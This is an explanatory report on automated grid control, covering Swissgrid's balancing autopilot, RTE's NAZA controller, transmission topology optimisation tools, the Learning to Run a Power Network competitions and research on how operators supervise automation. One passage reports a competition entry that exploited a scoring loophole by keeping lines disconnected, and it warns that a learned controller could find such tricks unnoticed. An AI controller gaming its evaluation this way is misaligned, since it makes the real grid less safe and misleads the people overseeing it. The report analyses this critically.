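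Other changes also reduced costs in 2025. Activations of secondary energy were 22 percent lower in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but Swissgrid (2026) attributes only part of this drop to the autopilot. Balance groups had improved their solar forecasts, 2024 had been an unusually bad year for extreme imbalances, and the autopilot ran for at most seven of the ten months. The autopilot plausibly saved some money, because it replaces an expensive product with a cheaper one, but the 22 percent drop is weak evidence of how much.

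The software activates reserves automatically only "up to a certain threshold", which Swissgrid does not specify. The annual report describes the same tool as making recommendations, but the blog article calls it fully automatic. Perhaps the software acts alone below the threshold and makes recommendations above it, but that is a guess.

Swissgrid also does not seem to have published the tool's forecast errors, the rules for overriding it, how often operators do so, or what happens when input data fail. Some of these figures must exist, because according to the job advertisement, engineers are expected to track the gains and losses their software causes. Swissgrid's (2025) agenda for a November 2025 meeting with market participants lists a talk called "Optimizer under Stress", so the company has at least discussed the tool's difficulties with them.

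According to the blog article, operators keep an overview by regularly checking and categorising the results. If they check after an order has gone out, they have at least 2.5 minutes before a plant begins to respond, and secondary reserve can offset a bad order after that. This does not establish whether people can keep up this checking for months.

### Why RTE needs fast corrections

RTE's controller manages congestion on the 63- and 90-kilovolt lines that connect many French wind and solar farms. For about five years, the company has deliberately built less of this grid than the farms would need at full output. It reduces their output during the few hours when the lines would otherwise overload and compensates the owners, according to its ten-year grid plan (RTE, 2025).

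The N-1 rule makes this harder. Suppose two parallel lines carry power out of a windy area, each with a permanent limit of 100 megawatts, and the wind farms produce 120. Each line carries 60, which is within its limit. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 120.

The grid company could prevent this by holding the wind farms to 100 megawatts all afternoon, in case a line fails. Or it could let them produce 120 and cut 20 megawatts only after a failure. A conductor takes time to heat up, so lines have emergency ratings that allow a higher current for a limited period. If the surviving line can carry 120 megawatts for a few minutes, making the cut within those minutes is enough. On most afternoons no line fails, so the farms lose no output.

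The correction then has to be reliable as well as quick, because otherwise protection will disconnect the overloaded line. An operator might manage it for one area on a calm day, but relying on operators would be much less safe across dozens of areas, perhaps in a storm that brings down several lines. RTE could have left the decision to people by building more lines or cutting output in advance, so cost also matters. But once a company chooses to run its lines this close to their limits, it needs a fast controller.

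### How NAZA controls a zone

RTE calls the controller NAZA, for new adaptive zone automaton. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) places it in the middle of three layers. Protection devices in the substations act within milliseconds as a last resort. NAZA works in seconds on an area of about ten substations. A centralised layer above it plans from minutes to days ahead and sets NAZA's targets.

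The original plan was for three zones with a large battery in each, able to store 20 megawatt-hours and to charge or discharge at 10 megawatts. Maeght, in *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, describes the division of work between the layers. The local controller sends orders every five seconds to the battery, the power plants and the switches. It uses model predictive control, and each cycle works roughly like this:

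1. The controller collects the power flows in the zone, the output of the farms and the battery's charge.
2. It compares each flow with the line's permanent and emergency limits.
3. Using a model of the zone, it calculates how possible orders would change the flows over the next few steps.
4. It picks the sequence that respects the limits at the lowest cost, for example with the least lost wind power, and sends only the first orders.

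The model in step 3 can be quite simple. If s is the share of a farm's power that flows through a given line, then

next flow = present flow + sum of (s × change in power) over all farms and batteries

In the example with one surviving line, s is 1 for every farm. The controller could charge the battery at 10 megawatts and cut the farms' output by 10, which reduces the flow from 120 to 100 megawatts. If the overload lasts, the battery will be full within two hours, and the controller will have to cut the farms' output by another 10 megawatts.

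Some of the physics does not fit a formula this simple. The effect of an order depends on the wind, for instance, because a cap of 30 megawatts does nothing to a farm that is producing 20. *Nonlinearity handling in MPC for Power Congestion management in sub-transmission areas* represents such conditions with yes-or-no variables, which turns the task into a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. The model also has to include orders that have not yet taken effect, because a farm takes time to reduce its output and the controller would otherwise order the same cut again five seconds later.

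The local controller has no forecast, so the planning layer has to prepare for overloads. It runs the N-1 analysis, takes any preventive action with the battery, and discharges the battery before an expected congestion so that there is room to absorb power. It also calculates what Maeght calls capacity tunnels, which allow other services to use the battery when the lines are not congested. If the planning layer leaves the battery full on a windy afternoon, the local controller can still cut wind power or operate switches, but it cannot use its cheapest option, which is to absorb power with the battery.

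### The difference from a fixed emergency scheme

Grid companies have used automatic emergency schemes for decades. A typical scheme follows a rule such as "if line A opens while it carries more than 80 megawatts, disconnect wind farm B". Engineers derive the rule from studies made months in advance. It is fast and anyone can read it, but it disconnects the whole farm even if a cut of 5 megawatts would be enough, and it covers only the failures the engineers studied.

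NAZA can tolerate errors in its own model because it calculates the size of the cut from current measurements and then checks the result. Suppose a line carries 10 megawatts too much, and the model assumes that each megawatt cut at a certain farm takes half a megawatt off the line. The controller orders a cut of 20 megawatts. If the true figure is only 0.4 megawatts, the line is still 2 megawatts over the limit. The next order cuts another 4 megawatts and leaves an overload of 0.4, and the one after that leaves 0.08. A fixed scheme with the same error would have stopped after the first cut, with the line still 2 megawatts over.

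But if the true effect were more than twice the assumed effect, full corrections would produce growing swings, as with the inverters on solar feeders.

Researchers developed this approach before RTE used it. In *Emergency alleviation of thermal overloads using model predictive control*, Otomega, Marinakis and colleagues designed a controller that brings currents below their limits within the time that protection allows, and pointed to feedback as the way to compensate for noisy measurements and model errors. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* simulated the combined use of batteries and curtailment with data from RTE.

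### Deployment in France

NAZA is past the pilot stage. The number of controllers rose from 3 at the end of 2022 to 15 at the end of 2024, according to *Développement d’un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), a report by the French energy regulator, CRE. CRE's targets for RTE are 10 more controllers in 2025, 10 in 2026, and 15 in both 2027 and 2028. If RTE meets them, France will have 65 by the end of 2028.

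The controllers mainly reduce wind and solar output. RTE estimates that its policy of building less and curtailing more made room for 18 gigawatts of extra capacity between 2021 and 2024 and avoided about 1.8 billion euros of investment, while curtailment cost roughly 15 million euros a year. These savings come from the policy as a whole, since only 15 controllers were in service at the end of the period. But the policy increasingly depends on automatic curtailment. RTE expects the amount of electricity it has to shift between plants to manage flows to grow from about 2 terawatt-hours in 2024 to as much as 8 in 2035.

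Solar capacity on the low-voltage networks of Enedis, the main French distribution company, roughly doubled from 5.5 gigawatts in 2021 to 11.5 in 2024, and most of it has no remote control, so an automatic controller cannot reduce its output. CRE reports that in some places the controllable farms are no longer enough to clear the congestion. Enedis is also introducing its own curtailment scheme, Reflex, and CRE required the two companies to make it compatible with NAZA by January 2026. If neither system took account of the other's commands, both could cut output for the same overload.

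Parisot's slides illustrate actual operation and show the controller's display in the control room. There seem to be no public data on how often NAZA acts, how much it cuts each time, or how often it has failed to clear an overload. Nobody can approve a new set of orders every five seconds, so people are out of the loop for each order. They may be on the loop for a congestion that lasts an hour, if the display lets them stop the controller or change its limits.

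### What an explicit model changes

Both systems solve an optimisation problem, so the label "AI" does not clearly distinguish them. They differ in where the numbers in the problem come from. NAZA's model consists of quantities that an engineer can calculate from the layout of the grid, such as line limits and the share of each farm's power that flows through a line. The Optimizer needs a forecast of the imbalance, which cannot be calculated from physical laws.

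This affects what an engineer can learn from a bad decision. If the companies store their data and software versions, an engineer can replay either controller and get the same order again. With NAZA, the replay also shows which line limit forced the cut. With the Optimizer, it would show, for example, that the software expected a shortage of 200 megawatts, but if the forecast was learned, the engineer may find no usable reason for that number.

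If a new wind farm connects to a zone, RTE's engineers can add it to the model and test the controller before the farm produces anything. A learned forecast may need months of new data when conditions change. They changed in Switzerland on 1 January 2026, when new prices began to reward balance groups for deviating from their schedules in ways that help the grid as a whole. Until then, balance groups had reason to stick to their schedules, and a model trained on data from 2024 and 2025 learned from that behaviour. The new prices could also lead balance groups to correct a shortage for which the Optimizer has just ordered energy, leaving the grid with a surplus. Swissgrid has not reported whether this happens.

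Behaviour can still be hard to predict even with an explicit model. When two farms could relieve a line at almost the same cost, a tiny change in a measurement can move the whole cut from one to the other. The owners would find that hard to anticipate even if they had the equations. The model can also be wrong, for example about whether a switch is open.

A learned forecast has one advantage for supervision, which is that it can be checked against measurements often. Swissgrid can compare the Optimizer's forecasts with the measured imbalance 96 times a day, or about 35,000 times a year, so it can know their typical error very well. NAZA's most important test is a line failure under heavy load, which may happen in a given zone only a few times a year, so RTE has to rely more on simulation and on reading the model.

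Average accuracy would still be a poor guide to performance on the rare days when imbalances use up all the reserves, which is when a bad order could do real harm. Swissgrid's engineers also develop the software in short cycles, so part of any long record comes from versions no longer running.

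## Automated changes to grid topology

RTE's controllers relieve overloaded lines mainly by cutting wind and solar output, so the grid loses cheap power. Topology reconfiguration, opening and closing switches to change the paths power takes, can sometimes relieve the same line without that loss. For years, distribution companies have let software do this after faults. On transmission grids, software mostly recommends changes and a person decides.

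### How a switch redirects power

A simple example grid has three nodes, A, B and C, with an identical line between each pair. A power plant at A sends 90 megawatts to customers at B. The power splits between the direct line A–B and the path through C, which has two lines and therefore twice the reactance. In the usual simplified model, flow multiplied by total reactance is the same for both paths, so the direct line carries 60 megawatts and the path through C carries 30.

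Suppose that line A–C can carry only 25 megawatts. A third of the plant's power takes the detour through C, so the grid company could turn the plant down to 75 megawatts and have a more expensive plant at B supply the other 15. If A–B can carry all 90 megawatts, an operator could instead open A–C, which would send all the power along A–B without changing any plant's output.

The drawback is that B now depends on A–B alone and loses power if that line fails. With A–C closed, power could still have reached B through C, although the plant would have had to cut its output very quickly to stay within the 25-megawatt limit.

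Operators can also split a substation. Many large substations have two busbars (the heavy conductors where lines, transformers and generators meet) joined by a switch called a coupler. While the coupler is closed, they act as a single node. Opening it creates two nodes, and the power flows then depend on which lines connect to which busbar. Every line stays in service, but the grid has fewer connections.

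### Why the search is hard

If a substation has n connections and each can go on either of two busbars, there are 2^n ways to assign them. Swapping the names of the busbars changes nothing electrically, so half of these are duplicates, which leaves 2^(n−1) distinct arrangements. That is 8 for 4 connections, 512 for 10, and more than 8 million for 24. When several substations can change at once, their counts multiply, so ten substations with ten connections each have 512^10 combinations, or about 10^27.

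The software also has to check each candidate for the loss of any single element, and for every hour of the day if the grid company is planning ahead. Engineers speed this up with distribution factors, which give the share of one line's flow that moves to another line when the first one opens:

new flow = old flow + L × flow on the opened line

In the three-node example, L is 1 for A–B when A–C opens, because the power has no other path. The new flow is 60 + 1 × 30 = 90 megawatts. This simplified calculation ignores voltage and reactive power. According to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a report on software for this task, it is typically within 1 to 2 percent of the full calculation but can be off by up to 25 percent. The full calculation takes about 18 times as long on a grid the size of Britain's, so most tools search with the simplified one and check only the best candidates with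 the full one.

### Restoring supply after a fault

Distribution grids are a much easier case. Most feeders have a tree-like layout, so each customer gets power from one direction, and open switches called ties separate neighbouring feeders. When a fault occurs, there are only a few sensible ways to bring customers back. Software for fault location, isolation and service restoration works through them in a fixed order:

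1. The feeder's breaker detects the short-circuit current and opens. It usually closes again after a short wait, because many faults, such as a branch brushing against a line, clear by themselves.
2. If the fault is still there, the breaker stays open. The software compares readings from sensors along the feeder. The fault lies between the last switch where fault current flowed and the first where it did not.
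3. The software opens the switches on either side of that section.
4. It closes the breaker, which restores customers between the substation and the fault.
5. It checks whether a neighbouring feeder has spare capacity. If so, it closes the tie and restores the customers beyond the fault.

The breaker opens in a fraction of a second. The remaining steps take seconds if the switches communicate directly and up to a few minutes if a central computer coordinates them. A crew that has to drive to each switch may need an hour.

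Suppose a fault hits a feeder that serves 2,000 customers in four equal sections, and the repair takes two hours. If a crew needs an hour to isolate the faulty section and restore the other three, 1,500 customers wait 60 minutes and 500 wait 120, a total of 150,000 customer-minutes. If software restores the 1,500 in one minute, the total falls to 61,500. The 500 customers on the faulty section still wait two hours, because switching cannot restore their supply before the repair.

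EPB, the city-owned utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, has one of the best-known automatic switching systems. A windstorm in July 2012 cut power to about 80,000 of its customers, and according to the US Department of Energy, automatic switching reduced that number to under 40,000 within seconds. The reduction probably overstates the restoration software's effect, because ordinary breakers also reclose after a temporary fault and would have restored power to some of those customers anyway.

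Step 5 can go wrong if the software underestimates demand. Rooftop solar panels may have been supplying half of a section's power before the fault, and their inverters typically wait several minutes before they reconnect. The neighbouring feeder therefore has to carry more load than the meters last recorded, and it could overload.

The most serious danger is to people. A line that has lost power may be lying on the ground, or a crew may be working on it. Closing a tie can energise the line from the far end, where the crew does not expect power. Before work starts, the control room tags the feeder in its software to block automatic and remote closing. The crew also opens and locks switches by hand, tests the line and connects it to earth. These manual precautions do not depend on the restoration software, which matters because a missing tag or an error in the network map could mislead both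 the software and the operator.

Restoration software doesn't need machine learning, and when it makes a bad switching decision, it usually affects a few thousand customers, many of whom are already without power. But a transmission company that opens the wrong switch may black out a region that had no problem before.

### TenneT's GridOptions tool

According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), transmission companies make minimal use of topology control because the right arrangement for a given situation is hard to find. One of the few tools to reach a control room is GridOptions, from the Dutch transmission company TenneT. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe its first version in *GridOptions Tool*. It covers a part of the 110-kilovolt grid that has nine controllable substations. Cheap land there has attracted solar developers, and power now flows in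 patterns that operators are not used to.

The tool takes TenneT's grid model and next-day forecasts of generation and demand. It calculates the flows for every permitted topology at every time step, both with the grid intact and after each single failure. To keep this manageable, the designers allow at most three open couplers and require at least two lines on each busbar. They also discard any topology in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

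A filter then favours topologies that stay within limits for many hours in a row. The tool combines these into strategies, each of which sets the topology for every time step of the day. It treats the choice of strategy as a route-finding problem, in which each step from one hour to the next carries a penalty that depends on line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. The route with the lowest total penalty is the best strategy for that set of penalties.

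The ranking depends on the weight given to each penalty. Suppose that leaving all couplers closed produces six overloaded hours, while two switching actions in the morning reduce this to one. If the penalty is 1 per overloaded hour and 2 per switching action, doing nothing totals 6 and switching totals 5, so switching ranks higher. If the penalty per switching action rises to 3, switching totals 7 and doing nothing ranks higher. No single set of weights is correct, so the tool tries many at random, groups similar results and keeps about 20 to 30 strategies that differ in useful ways. The simulator that TenneT already uses in operation then checks these with a full calculation.

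Operators see a table with the highest line loading in each hour, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. They can select any strategy to look at individual failures, and they make the final choice, perhaps using information the software did not have. The evening study leaves time for this. Operators prefer to keep all couplers closed if the forecast allows.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent, and that the tool's proposals were significantly better than those operators usually consider. They present only one example day and leave analysing a large set of days to a later article, so the typical benefit is uncertain.

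The first deployment was more cautious than the design. A new search every evening took too long, and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar strategies each day, so TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist of strategies, which the tool tests against each day's forecast. Engineers run the full search separately on past days and update the list about once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. Researchers have since studied how operators work with the tool.

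Faster computers may remove one of these obstacles. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool from Elia Group, which owns transmission companies in Belgium and Germany. The tool makes random changes to promising topologies and keeps the best result for each amount of switching, so planners can compare a cautious option with a more aggressive one. Graphics processors evaluate tens of thousands of candidates a second, and the whole process takes under 15 minutes.

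That limit exists because people have to review the results. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to choose a topology, and those in Belgium aim to finish in 30. The tool does not check short-circuit currents or whether generators would stay in step after a fault, so the planners need time to check both. Two European transmission companies were testing the tool in May 2026.

### What the tools save and what they lack

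NESO looked for tools like these around the world in 2025. It interviewed nine grid operators and six vendors, and counted 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States using partly developed tools. None of the tools could handle line limits, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale.

NESO found that the tools' weakest point is their connection to the rest of the control room. They are not integrated with SCADA or the energy management system, and most vendors have to build a separate copy of the network model. A support team typically runs the software and then advises the operators. If the copy is out of date, the software may recommend opening a coupler that is already open, or miss a line that is out for repair. Even if the software searches well, it would be reckless to let it change the grid automatically through such a connection.

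The report lists automated execution of 95 percent of switching actions as a feature of the best vendor products. It does not specify whether this means sending commands to live breakers, which would be hard to reconcile with its finding that current tools are confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

Even so, the financial case for advisory software is strong. Britain spent £2,506 million on balancing its transmission system in 2023/24, and NESO estimates that software able to combine two or three switching actions could save 1 to 3 percent of that, or about £25 million to £75 million a year. NESO's headline figure is the top of that range. A commercial service that deals only with line limits would cost £1 million to £5 million a year. Full automation would cost £50 million to £100 million over several years, and NESO's plan for a complete tool runs to 2036.

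There is less evidence from actual use. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) attributes the largest saving, $100 million, to MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, but does not explain how MISO calculated the figure or what period it covers. In a British trial in 2020/21, a single recommendation saved £425,000.

*Transmission Topology Optimization*, a 2026 technology profile from Idaho National Laboratory, is much more positive than NESO's assessment. It gives the software the top score for technical readiness, 9 out of 9, because utilities have used it successfully. The two assessments are compatible because the laboratory considers whether the software works commercially, while NESO considers whether it is part of the control room's own systems. The laboratory also notes that a company can use the software for decision support instead of autonomous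 control.

Simulated savings vary widely, depending on how congested the grid is and how much freedom the software has. Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Reconfiguration*, cut operating costs by up to 18.4 percent on congested test grids. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, let the software choose only among a few topologies for two substations at a time, and saved at most 0.147 percent of generation costs.

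### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Most research on learned topology control grew out of a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The organisers wanted a shared test that would speed up research as the ImageNet dataset had done for computer vision, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). Each entry is a program that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can open or close lines, change the connections inside substations or do nothing, and in later rounds it can also change generation. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects, which may overload others, and the run ends if the grid collapses.

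*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the first round lasted six weeks from May 2019 and that reinforcement learning did best. That grid had only 20 lines and 5 generators. The 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). One of that year's winners adjusted its neural network through random variation and selection instead of standard reinforcement learning.

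Later winners relied more on looking ahead. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) lists a 2022 winner based on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, and a 2023 winner that combined reinforcement learning with handwritten rules. Programs without reinforcement learning also took several top-three places. The competitions showed early on that a learned controller could keep a simulated grid running, but not that learning was necessary.

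### Learning compared with search

Zetto and colleagues tested the AlphaZero approach on the 14-substation grid from the first competition. When a line's loading passes 98 percent of its limit, the program tries actions in a simulator, then further actions after those, and builds a tree of possible futures. At each branch it picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average reward so far, P is the probability a neural network gives it, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the program has tried this action, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. An action with Q = 0.8, P = 0.5 and n = 49 scores 0.9. An action with Q = 0.6, P = 0.2 and n = 4 scores 1.0, so the program tries it next, even though its average reward is lower.

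The table shows how long each program kept the grid running, out of a maximum of 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

| Program | Average steps survived | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 89 | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 847 | 10.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO), changing generation | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| The same method, changing topology | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| The same, after training on recorded good actions | 4,130 | 51.2% |
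| Best version of PPO, with handwritten rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero approach, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero approach, reward for survival only | 7,937 | 98.4% |

Deep Q-learning did far worse than leaving the grid alone, so a learned controller can be harmful. The best result is impressive, but these are peak scores from training runs, which overstate the performance of every method. The AlphaZero program also needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the next-best method.

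Most of the success seems to come from the search. A version that searched the tree without learned guidance survived 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 for a comparable version with guidance. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the intelligence may come more from search and physics-based rules than from the learned policy. Search also benefits from a simulator that follows the same equations as the grid under test, an advantage no control room has.

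Larger grids are harder to control. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, used a language model to help train a controller. When an action scored badly, the language model proposed a better one, the simulator checked it, and the controller learned from the corrected example. The language model plays no part once training ends. On a grid with 118 connection points, the controller kept the grid running for an average of 357 steps, which is only about 30 hours. The same learning method without the language model averaged 92 steps, and the strongest alternative averaged 271.

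On a smaller grid with 36 substations, a simple physics-based rule had overloads in 0.45 percent of steps, compared with 0.82 percent for the new controller, but the rule kept the grid running only half as long.

The 2026 competition also used a 118-point grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with no learned decision rule. The program uses distribution factors and optimisation to find promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, lost renewable power and changes in generation. It completed 189 of 208 scenarios and ranked among the top five.

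Part of that score comes from a loophole. The competition simulates sudden outages as attacks on certain lines, and it cancels an attack if one of the target lines in that region is already out of service. The program therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid could run without it. On a real grid, this would not prevent outages from causes such as lightning, and it would make the next failure more dangerous. The researchers disclose the trick, but a learned controller could find a similar one by trial and error without anyone noticing.

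### Why operators still approve transmission switching

People have time to review these changes before approving them. The Dutch tool works the evening before, and German planners have 45 minutes. That is enough time to check a handful of switching actions, so removing the approval step would save little. A bad change could also do much more harm than one on a distribution feeder.

If RTE's controller cuts too little wind power, it can cut more a few seconds later, but a coupler is either open or closed, so opening it has its whole effect at once. If the model was wrong, the operator can try to close the coupler again, but a heavily overloaded line may disconnect first.

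Moving a grid to a good topology can overload lines along the way. In a five-node example from Morsy and colleagues, the cheapest arrangement requires a split substation and a new generation schedule. Changing generation first loads one line to 112 percent of its limit, and splitting the substation first loads another to 105 percent. The safe route is to move generation to an intermediate level that suits both topologies, split the substation, and then finish moving generation. For some targets no such level exists, and the grid has to pass through other topologies first, if it can reach the target at all. If software recommends only the final state, the operator has to work out a safe sequence.

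Switching also affects protection. In the three-node example, a short circuit at B draws current from A along two paths. If each line has reactance x, the two paths together have a reactance of 2x/3. Opening A–C raises this to x, so the fault current falls by a third, ignoring the reactance of the plant itself. A relay set for the higher current may then respond too slowly or not at all. Bastianel and colleagues argue that companies should therefore restrict the choice to a few topologies, so that engineers can run short-circuit and stability studies on them in advance.

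Wear on breakers is a weaker objection. Many breakers can withstand tens of thousands of operations, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026). One that can withstand 20,000 would last 27 years at two operations a day, but only about ten weeks if a controller used it every five minutes. The objection therefore applies to controllers that switch very often, not to automation in general. A more practical obstacle is that some switches have no remote control, so someone has to drive to the substation to operate them.

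Rare errors are the hardest to rule out. If a controller makes four changes a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, it will make a dangerous change about once every seven years, which could cost far more than years of savings. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent tests with no failures. The competition's 208 scenarios are too few, and even the best-ranked programs fail some of them. A runtime safety filter could block some bad commands, and researchers have tested one, but it would also need accurate information about the grid.

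Companies also have little financial incentive to automate topology changes. The Idaho laboratory points out that American utilities earn a return on new equipment but little on software, while most of the savings from lower congestion go to customers. Some traders hold financial contracts valued on the assumption of a fixed grid, and they may object if switching changes the flows.

Fixed emergency schemes and RTE's controllers do some switching on transmission grids automatically, but engineers studied the possible actions beforehand. TenneT's monthly shortlist is similar in that engineers and operators have already examined every strategy on it. Letting software choose from such a list would be a much smaller step than letting it search freely among 10^27 combinations, but there seems to be no public account of a transmission company taking that smaller step.

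## What happens to an operator who supervises automation

Operators approve transmission switching plans and check the orders that Swissgrid's autopilot sends, so that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, mainly in aviation and process plants, and have found several ways supervision weakens. Much less evidence comes from grid control rooms, and nobody seems to have run some of the most important tests there.

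### Why the leftover tasks are the hardest

In the classic argument of *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much of the work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argues that these tasks can be harder than the original job, and that automation removes the practice that would prepare someone for them.

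Watching an automated system is hard because almost nothing happens. In experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Swissgrid's operators regularly check and categorise the autopilot's results, and they could come to do this just as inattentively.

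In August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working without warning, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour while lines were tripping. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The operators had little reason to look for trouble while the alarms were silent, though *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* uses the blackout as an example of human error.

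An operator who takes over from automation needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for that and must act on very little information.

Supervising automation requires knowledge that fades without use. Suppose eight senior operators deal with 40 cases of congestion a month, or five each. If software takes over 90 percent of them, four a month remain, and each operator gets one every two months. These cases are also likely to be the hardest, because the software could not solve them. The first operators of an automated system can draw on years of manual work, but their successors will not have that experience.

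Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check the software's decisions. A company often automates a decision because software can take more information into account than a person can. The operator then cannot tell in real time whether the decision is right, only whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". The objection is weaker for switching plans, because a simulator can check whether a plan keeps every line within its limits, even if nobody can tell whether a better plan exists.

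### Agreeing too easily, or refusing to use the tool

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. An operator may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. The participants followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

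Requiring an operator to approve every action does not remove the bias toward relying too much on software. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which people over-relied on it even though they kept the formal authority to decide. When there are many decisions, people tend to approve them without properly reviewing them.

More accurate software can make this worse. Suppose an operator reviews 20 recommendations a day. If one in 100 is wrong, the operator sees an error about every five days and has a reason to stay alert. If one in 10,000 is wrong, errors are about 500 days apart on average, so the operator may go more than a year in which agreeing is always correct.

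Operators also reject automation that works. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes process operators who disable advanced control when they do not understand or trust it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Swissgrid's operators hardly used their balancing tool while it only gave advice, partly because it took so much time.

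### Experiments on people kept out of the loop

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules. The five levels of automation ranged from no help to a system that decided and acted by itself. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

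Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Under full automation, participants still perceived the basic facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. The loss was smaller when people kept more control over the decisions.

Endsley and David Kaber followed this up with a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people worked at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. In normal operation, they benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. But after a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. On a grid, letting software do the switching once an operator clicks "yes"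 might therefore work well on ordinary days but make recovery from a failure harder.

People can also misunderstand what the automation is doing. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, cites an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A similar confusion could happen with Oracle's voltage software, which runs the same optimiser in manual and automatic mode. An operator who wrongly believed it was in automatic mode would wait for the software to carry out its plan, which it would not do in manual mode.

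Much of this evidence comes from aviation or short laboratory tasks, so it applies only partly to grid operators. Pilots may have to fly by hand within seconds, and their manual skill deteriorates without practice. Grid operators do not control frequency by hand, so losing that kind of skill matters less for them. They also work in teams and may know their network from years of experience. The findings about attention and diagnosis should transfer better, because they depend less on the particular machine.

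*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* points out that grid dispatchers work in closed rooms and deal with the grid only through their computer systems. Pilots and drivers can often look out of the window, but if a grid's controller and display use the same faulty measurement, the operator may have nothing to compare it with. None of the experiments shows how large these effects would be in a grid control room.

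### How TenneT's operators work with advice

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) studied operators at TenneT, which uses the GridOptions tool. In two control room sessions, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. Koster's thesis, which appears to describe the same visits, reports that Koster observed eight operators during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. TenneT did not allow recordings, so the evidence is largely notes and sketches.

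During the visits, the forecasts missed a case of congestion. A senior operator isolated part of the grid to redirect the power, a "quick and dirty" fix that left the grid at higher risk for a while. The operator then had to search through several separate systems and compare forecasts with measurements to find the cause. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur.

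This operator could relieve the overload before understanding its cause, a skill that might fade if software handled most congestion. Koster suggests that AI could continuously compare forecasts with measurements, because doing it by hand takes a lot of time and effort. That would probably help, but operators also use the comparison to check their own decisions. If software did all of it, they might understand the grid less well, as the participants in the 1995 experiment did under full automation.

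Koster and colleagues propose a different role for the operator depending on the time available:

- A day ahead, when forecasts still disagree, the operator compares scenarios and looks for a plan that works in several of them.
- Later, with a clearer forecast, the operator fixes the arrangement of one substation, asks the software to optimise the next and builds a plan in stages.
- In real time, the operator restricts the search, for example to one region and less than five minutes, and picks a plan from the results.

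They designed a screen for this but did not measure whether it improves decisions. The 1999 experiment is a reason to test the screen, because people and the computer performed worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

An earlier test did measure how operators used GridOptions. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, gave 11 small tasks to each of the eight senior operators who use it. Four needed no help, and nobody failed a task. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success, but only 69 for trust. Three of the operators then worked on larger tasks and reported almost no workload. The researchers had chosen two of these three because they did so well in the first round.

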